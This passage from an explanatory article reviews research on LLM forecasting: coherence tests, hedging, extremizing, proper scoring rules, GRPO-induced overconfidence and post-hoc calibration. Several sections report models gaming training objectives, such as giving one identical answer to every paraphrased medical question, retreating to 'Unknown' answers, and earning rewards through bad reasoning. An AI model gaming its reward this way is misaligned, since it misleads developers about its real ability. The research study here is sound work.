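Treating the basic questions as separate coin flips doesn't work if they are logically connected. The forecaster can instead list the possible outcomes and give each the same probability. In an election, for example, a candidate might lose, win by less than 5 points, or win by more. Giving each outcome a third means the candidate has a 67% chance of winning and a 33% chance of winning by more than 5 points, which is coherent. The forecaster has to understand the questions but doesn't need to know who the candidate is.

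Adding more checks would not expose this forecaster. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) bases its test on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a combination of bets that guarantees a profit. Bets that guaranteed a profit against the coin forecasts would also guarantee a profit on real fair coins, which is impossible. The paper's example of a coherent but inaccurate forecaster is one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%.

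Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a share, dividing possible returns into four ranges. The ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is in the top range" or "the return is in one of the bottom two". For each model, they computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. It ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

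An uninformative forecaster who gave each of the four ranges 25% would break this pattern. It would be perfectly coherent, ahead of all 15 models on that measure, but its Brier score would be 0.214, close to the worst. That score is the same wherever the return falls. The four single ranges add 0.75 to the total squared error, the six pairs 1.5 and the four triples 0.75. Dividing the total of 3 by the 14 events gives 0.214.

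Comparing this forecaster with the usual benchmark of 0.25 would overstate its skill, because logic alone is enough to know that a return is more likely to fall in three of the ranges than in one. The same problem affects any test that includes compound questions. If a forecaster gives "A and B" 25% and "A or B" 75%, the forecasts may separate likely events from unlikely ones quite well without containing any information about A or B.

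Ignoring the news can even make forecasts more coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a recent headline to the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became much less coherent. A headline can shift a model's answers to two related questions in inconsistent ways, which doesn't happen when a forecaster ignores it.

### How hedging improves the results

As with Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, hedging brings the total for an event and its opposite closer to 100%. If a model moves two forecasts of 60% halfway to 50%, their total misses 100% by 10 points instead of 20, although the model understands the event no better than before. The miss is the sum of the two forecasts' distances from 50%:

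p + q − 1 = (p − 0.5) + (q − 0.5).

Halving both distances therefore halves the miss and cuts the squared miss to a quarter. It also halves the gap between answers to two paraphrases and the gap between two forecasts in the wrong order. A developer who chose between models on these checks alone would tend to pick the one that hedges more.

A coherence test can reveal this kind of hedging when there are three or more possible outcomes. Forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% for three candidates add up to 100%. Moving each forecast halfway to 50% gives 50%, 40% and 35%, which add up to 125%. But a forecaster who hedged toward one third would keep the total at 100% and pass the test.

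Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by reducing the contradictions between them. For each question, they also asked the model for the probability of the opposite outcome, then replaced the first forecast with a compromise between the two answers. If the model gave both outcomes 60%, the compromise was 50%. They then applied the procedure to its own output, up to four levels deep. The average inconsistency between forecasts of opposite outcomes fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201.

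Violations on the conditional check also doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. A drift toward 50% could explain only part of this increase, because a forecaster who always answers 50% scores just 0.069 on that check.

Repairing disagreements between paraphrases worked better, and improved the Brier score to 0.175. This repair averages the log odds of several answers to the same question, so it probably removed random error, as averaging several runs does. Overall, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain from their repairs, either in accuracy or on the checks they had not targeted.

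Fluri and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases.

### How extremizing affects coherence

Extremizing enlarges contradictions between forecasts for opposite outcomes. If an event and its opposite are both forecast at 60%, multiplying the log odds by √3 raises each forecast to 67%, so their excess over 100% grows from 20 percentage points to 34. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the same factor slightly worsened accuracy and raised the squared error on opposites by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076. Forecasts for opposites that add up to 100% still do after extremizing, because the formula treats both sides of a question alike.

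With three or more outcomes, extremizing can break forecasts that were coherent. If the three candidates have 50%, 30% and 20%, applying √3 to each forecast separately leaves the first at 50% and lowers the others to 19% and 8%. The total is then 77%. To keep it at 100%, the forecaster can extremize all the outcomes together:

new probability of outcome i = pᵢ^a / (p₁^a + p₂^a + … + pₙ^a).

For two outcomes this is the ordinary formula. For the three candidates, a factor of √3 gives about 62%, 25.5% and 12.5%. The leader's chance rises because the joint formula moves the forecasts away from equal shares, here one third each, rather than away from 50%. If there is a better prior than equal shares, the forecaster can move the forecasts away from that prior instead by multiplying each pᵢ^a by the outcome's prior probability to the power 1 − a before dividing by the new total.

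Yuan and colleagues extremized each forecast separately, but the squared error on sets of three or more outcomes still fell by 5%, probably because GPT-5.1's forecasts for such sets added up to well over 100%, as Metaculus had found with bots. In the earlier example of five candidates with 30% each, extremizing with √3 lowers each forecast to 19% and the total from 150% to 94%. Simply shrinking every forecast toward 0% reduced this error by 20%, which also suggests that the totals were too high. Extremizing may therefore have introduced a fault that offset the excessive totals.

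### Rewarding confidence without outcomes

Training a model on coherence can teach it to give empty answers, because training tends to find the easiest way to reduce the loss. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer paraphrased questions about medical images consistently, and it learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding an accuracy term to the loss prevented this.

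Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to exclude the 50/50 answer without using any correct answers. They wanted to read what a language model treats as true from its activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. They wrote out each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activations for both versions. They then trained a small formula, called a probe, to turn each set of activations into the probability that the statement is true. If the two probabilities are p and q, the loss is

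(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes incoherence, and a probe could reduce it to zero by always giving 50%. The second is the confidence term, which is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero:

| "Yes" statement | "No" statement | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
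| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method suits questions with definite answers, such as whether cats are mammals. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that removing the confidence term reduces accuracy more than removing the consistency term. Other ways of blocking the 50/50 answer did not make up for the loss, so the confidence term must also help the probe find the right answers.

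For future events, the same term penalizes honest uncertainty. If a forecaster has good grounds for giving an event a 70% chance, reporting 70% for the event and 30% for its negation incurs a penalty of 0.09, while reporting 100% and 0% incurs no penalty. An honest 50% incurs the largest penalty of any coherent answer. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so unjustified certainty scores as well as justified certainty. If such events happen 70% of the time, reporting 100% instead of 70% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

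Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that is certain of every wrong answer also gets a perfect loss, as the last two rows of the table show. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires knowing some correct answers. They also describe how compound statements could, in principle, identify the right labelling.

### How well coherence tracked accuracy

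Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if real models don't behave like the empty forecaster. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight language models, running most of them both with and without written reasoning. They used one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between violations and Brier scores. Since lower is better for both, a positive number means more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

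| Checks | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven that a constant 50% passes | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three that it fails | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Combined score for all ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best single guide, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The check on opposites, the simplest and most familiar, had correlations of 0.60 on platform questions and −0.36 on news questions. The "and" check was the only other one of the seven with a correlation above 0.5 on both sets.

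A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can't pass the three harder checks by staying near 50%. It has to rate two things happening together as less likely than one of them. The fair-coin forecaster does this too, but there is no sign that any of the tested models forecast that way.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. More capable models also tend to do better across tasks. The models' error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined coherence score.

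None of the models in this comparison had been trained to pass these checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on coherence could score better on the checks without forecasting any better, as happened when they adjusted forecasts to make the probabilities of opposite outcomes consistent. The correlation between coherence and accuracy might then disappear after developers had begun to rely on it.

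### Training for coherence and accuracy together

Yuan and colleagues trained for both at once. For each original question, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately and recorded its reasoning. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts and reasoning for the whole group and revise each forecast.

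The loss had three parts with about equal weight. The first was the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The second penalized violations within each group, and the third penalized distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts to discourage large unexplained changes.

On new questions, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn and tried simpler alternatives. All the changes in the table are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements:

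| Method | Brier score | Violations on opposites and sets of alternatives | Violations on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency term in the loss | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| No reasoning from GPT-5.1 | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts, with no training | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
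| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its own forecasts | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

Dropping the consistency term made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to accuracy, but it eliminated much of the gain in coherence. Removing the reasoning left coherence almost intact but eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. The contradictions showed that something was wrong, but identifying which forecast to change required the evidence behind the forecasts.

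Training on outcomes alone still removed about half of the violations on opposites and alternatives. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a small model's long-term forecasts became more consistent when it was rewarded for correct answers and good Brier scores, with no reward for coherence. In these experiments, training for accuracy improved coherence more reliably than enforcing coherence improved accuracy.

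The fifth row of the table has a weak mathematical guarantee behind it. Actual outcomes always obey the laws of probability, so moving a group of incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent values lowers their total squared error whatever happens. For example, two forecasts of 60% for an event and its opposite have a total squared error of 0.52 whichever occurs, while two forecasts of 50% have 0.50. A single forecast in the group can still get worse, though. The correction also doesn't change forecasts that are already coherent, even if they are uninformative.

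All of these versions kept the Brier score in the loss. Removing it would have shown whether training on coherence alone leads this model to give uninformative answers, although the penalty for moving away from GPT-5.1's forecasts would have limited any such shift.

### What to pair with a coherence test

Anyone who judges forecasts with a coherence test should also apply a proper scoring rule to basic questions with known outcomes. Calibration can't replace that score, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without any information. The score also needs a baseline, and fair-coin forecasts for the same questions are easy to calculate. A model that passes the coherence test but can't beat them has shown only that its forecasts are logically consistent. A harder baseline forecasts each question using the past frequency of "yes" for questions of its type, which takes some knowledge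 but no insight into the particular case.

A forecast about 2040 can't be scored yet, and the nearest substitute is to score the model on similar questions that close within months. Coherence then links its short-term forecasts to its long-term ones. For example, a model that gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 can't coherently give it a 20% chance of happening by 2040. But any 2040 forecast from 30% to 100% would pass this test, so a good short-term record doesn't show how well the model forecasts further ahead.

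## Can training remove the hedging without causing overconfidence?

Developers can train a language model on past questions by rewarding its forecasts according to what happened. This has made several models better calibrated when the reward was a proper scoring rule and the training algorithm preserved that rule's incentives. There is less evidence that it removes hedging, because many of the models researchers have trained or corrected were overconfident to begin with.

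### What different rewards teach

A right-or-wrong reward pushes a model toward certainty, while the Brier score rewards reporting its actual estimate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the right-or-wrong reward, a model that answers "yes" with probability p gets 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p points on average, which rises until p reaches 100%. If the model instead states p as its forecast and its reward is the negative of its Brier score, the slope of its expected reward is 1.4 − 2p. This is positive below 70% and negative above it, so training pushes the forecast toward 70% from either side.

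*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method that can fix the right-or-wrong reward by subtracting the probability the model gave to the answer it chose. Suppose "yes" is correct 70% of the time but the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Then "yes" earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and "no" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes "yes" less likely. Once the model answers "yes" 70% of the time, both answers earn zero on average and training no longer favors either.

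A proper scoring rule can't supply missing evidence, and weak evidence is hard to learn from. Suppose 27% of all events happen, but a faint clue marks out a group with a 35% chance. Forecasting 35% instead of 27% for that group improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0064. On a single question, the change improves the score by 0.11 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.05 if it doesn't. The model would need about 570 questions from that group before the average improvement was twice its standard error. With fewer, it may learn to forecast the base rate with or without the clue, which would leave it calibrated but uninformative.

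In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) list noisy outcomes and the scarcity of similar events among the main difficulties of training models to forecast. They also warn that a model can earn rewards without learning to reason well, because bad reasoning often gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

Open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, avoid lucky guesses, but a model trained on them may decline to answer. Chandak and colleagues had their model give an answer and the probability that it was right. Their version of the Brier reward gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer with stated probability q, and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best answer has a chance c of being right, stating c maximizes its expected reward, which is then c². For a 5% guess that is only 0.0025, barely more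 than the zero it gets for answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Trained with this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" at almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

Rewarding the model only for right answers made its calibration worse, so Chandak and colleagues added the two rewards together, which cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The 5% guess now earns 0.0525 on average, so it is worth making. The point for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still does best by stating 5%.

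### How an algorithm can undo a proper reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With forecasts, this division can turn the Brier score back into a right-or-wrong reward.

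Suppose the model gives two forecasts, 68% and 72%, for an event with a 70% chance. The table shows how far the reward for the 72% forecast is from the average of the two:

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.012 | −0.028 | 0 |
| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without division, the larger penalty for a miss exactly offsets the more frequent gains, so the forecasts stay around 70%. Division makes gains and losses the same size, so training favours the higher forecast because the event usually happens. Training would favour 98% over 94% by the same +0.4, even though 94% has the better expected Brier score.

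*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), by Bereket and Leskovec, shows that this bias pushes models toward overconfidence and grows once a model is very overconfident. Without the division, the training signal is approximately unbiased.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, where division can make forecasts too extreme, too flat or skewed toward particular outcomes. In their experiments, division made forecasts too extreme under both the Brier and logarithmic score rewards. This mainly worsened the calibration term rather than resolution. The model still picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

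### A 14-billion-parameter forecaster

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, after training a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, gave a probability, and was penalised by its Brier score. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each so that it couldn't memorise the outcomes. The researchers began with 10,000 market questions and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones.

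With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Removing the division reduced the share in those two tenths to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish.

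The researchers then penalised gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and missing explanations, and limited the length of the text. With these safeguards and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. The shares of extreme forecasts alone can't show which version was best calibrated, since the right share depends on how many questions were nearly settled.

They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is again the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

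| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, and the ReMax system was significantly more accurate than o1, a much larger model. Some of that advantage came from combining seven answers. An earlier ReMax model, trained on the 10,000 market questions, had a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 0.067. The market's forecasts were still much better than those of every model.

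These results show that training on outcomes can avoid the collapse into overconfidence. They don't show that the original model hedged, because calibration error is the same whether forecasts are too timid or too bold.

### Forecasters trained in 2026

In 2026 some of the same researchers tested how much the choice of proper scoring rule matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with five different rules. They used GRPO without the division and tested each version on 965 new questions:

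| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasises the middle | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules give a model its highest expected reward for reporting the correct probability, but they differ in how much they penalise errors in different parts of the scale. Beta(8,8) gives errors around 50% nearly 1,300 times the weight of errors around 10%, so a model trained with it gains little reward from learning the difference between 5% and 15%. This probably explains why its calibration hardly improved.

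These results come closest to showing that training reduces hedging. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often than the original. The original may have hedged on unlikely events or leaned toward "yes". The researchers ran most versions only once, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the same model on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used the Brier score because training with the logarithmic score was less stable, perhaps because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0, always answering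 18.8% scores 22.3, and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic reports no calibration figures, so the gain could have come from better calibration, better resolution or both.

The model that Ye and colleagues trained also learned to search for its own evidence. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, and had it forecast each training event on several dates before the outcome was known. On new questions, many with more than two possible outcomes, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale, where giving every outcome an equal chance scored 0.771.

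To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. They also had four models, including these two, forecast from the articles the original model had found and from those the trained model had found. The trained model's articles improved the four models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from using the evidence better, although that includes drawing better conclusions as well as stating them with the right confidence.

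### Learning from human forecasts

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* learns from both yes-or-no outcomes and crowd forecasts, which also show how likely people thought each event was and how much they agreed. It is a one-billion-parameter language model that reads a question and a larger model's forecast, then produces a distribution of possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates the calibrator's uncertainty.

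The training loss combines the logarithmic score on the outcome with a measure of how far the calibrator's distribution is from the distribution of human forecasts. For Metaculus questions, the human distribution is made up of individual people's forecasts. Polymarket provides only prices, so the calibrator learns from how the price varied over time, which is not the same as disagreement between people.

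On 1,614 test questions, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. Training on outcomes alone gave a Brier score of 0.128, so the human forecasts helped only a little. The larger models' original forecasts were overconfident in this test, so the calibrator mostly corrected overconfidence.

The researchers also distorted the human forecasts used in training, to see how much their quality mattered. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over a slightly different set of training runs:

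| Human forecasts used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.126 | 0.036 |
| Distance from 50% halved | 0.157 | 0.174 |
| Distance from 50% increased by half | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Raised by 10 percentage points | 0.137 | 0.109 |
| Lowered by 10 percentage points | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| None | 0.127 | 0.030 |

The distortions are applied to probabilities, not log odds. Halving a forecast's distance from 50% turns 10% into 30%, while increasing the distance by half turns 30% into 20%. That increase would push any forecast below about 17% or above about 83% outside the 0–100% range.

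Training the calibrator on compressed human forecasts gave much worse results than using no human forecasts. Only 17% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141, better than the calibrator trained on compressed forecasts. Most of the harm probably came from compression raising low probabilities. Compression turns an average forecast of 17% into 33.5%, and an error of 16.5 points on every question would add 0.027 to the Brier score, compared with the actual increase of 0.031.

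If a crowd's average is too close to 50%, a model trained to match it will probably learn the same fault. Developers should therefore check crowd forecasts against outcomes before training on them, and correct any compression toward 50%. But the experiment doesn't justify extremizing crowd forecasts routinely. The improvement from 0.126 to 0.125 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers also note that sharpening had an advantage here because it moves most forecasts toward "no", the usual outcome.

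### Reading a forecast from inside the model

If a model hedges, its activations might contain a better estimate than the one it states. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on open-ended forecasting questions. For each question, the model writes an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer would be right.

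The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it, so the model was overstating its confidence, not hedging. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time.

The probe and the stated probabilities were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer got the higher probability from the probe 75.6% of the time and had the higher stated probability 75.8% of the time. There is therefore no sign that the probe had extra information about which answers were right. It had learned from past outcomes how often such answers are right, and a correction fitted to the stated probabilities might have worked as well.

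In two general-purpose models, the activations did seem to contain something more:

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Right answer ranked higher, stated | Right answer ranked higher, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69.1% | 78.3% |

Sarfati and colleagues then removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability. The probe's ranking advantage remained significant for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

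A probe can find information that the model never uses to choose its stated probability, so even for GLM-4.5-Air, the result doesn't mean that the model had a better forecast and withheld it. For example, Eternis-Forecaster was right about 90% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they did not. A probe could predict success by detecting signs of useful articles, without revealing any private belief. These probabilities are also about whether the model's own answers are correct, so they don't show whether it would hedge on a yes-or-no event.

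Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of hedging, because a sentence about caution may have little to do with what determined the forecast. In the same study, the researchers removed one news article at a time and looked at the 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 23% of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

### Training or a correction afterward?

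A correction such as Platt scaling needs only a record of forecasts and outcomes, so it works on commercial models that users can't retrain. Fitting it takes almost no computing power. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator needs a single graphics processor for training, while Turtel and Franklin's team used eight high-end ones for their 14-billion-parameter model.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* includes a comparison of both approaches for two Qwen3 models. The forecasting-trained version of the smaller one is the model by Chandak and colleagues. Turtel's team trained the larger one with a logarithmic reward. The researchers fitted the corrections to earlier Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then tested all the methods on later questions from those sites and on questions from Kalshi. The table gives Brier scores:

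| Method | 8 billion, familiar sites | 8 billion, Kalshi | 32 billion, familiar sites | 32 billion, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.185 | 0.258 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.258 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| Forecasting training | 0.157 | 0.244 | 0.137 | 0.258 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.137 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.228 |

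The version of Platt scaling in this test multiplies the probability itself, not its log odds, then converts the result back to a probability, so it is not the same as extremizing.

On the familiar sites, isotonic regression matched or beat forecasting training and took far less computation. But training also slightly improved how well both models separated events that happened from events that didn't, which the simple corrections left almost unchanged. Applying isotonic regression after training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.157 to 0.139 and the larger model's from 0.137 to 0.134.

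On Kalshi, the simple corrections didn't improve either model, and forecasting training helped the smaller model but harmed the larger one. A correction fitted to questions that mostly resolve "no" may lower forecasts too much on questions that resolve "yes" more often. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator did better, perhaps because it takes each question's content into account and can adjust two forecasts of 30% differently. Chandak and colleagues found that their model's calibration gains carried over to general benchmarks, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of data as a need for future work.

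Both the training and the correction need updating when a better model appears. Developers must repeat the training on the new model, ideally with events that happened after its training data ended. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on new real-world outcomes each day. Refitting a correction takes much less computation but is just as necessary. Suppose a correction multiplies log odds by 1.5 to offset an old model's hedging, and the provider replaces that model with a calibrated one. The correction would then turn an accurate forecast of 80% into 89%, making the new model's forecasts overconfident.
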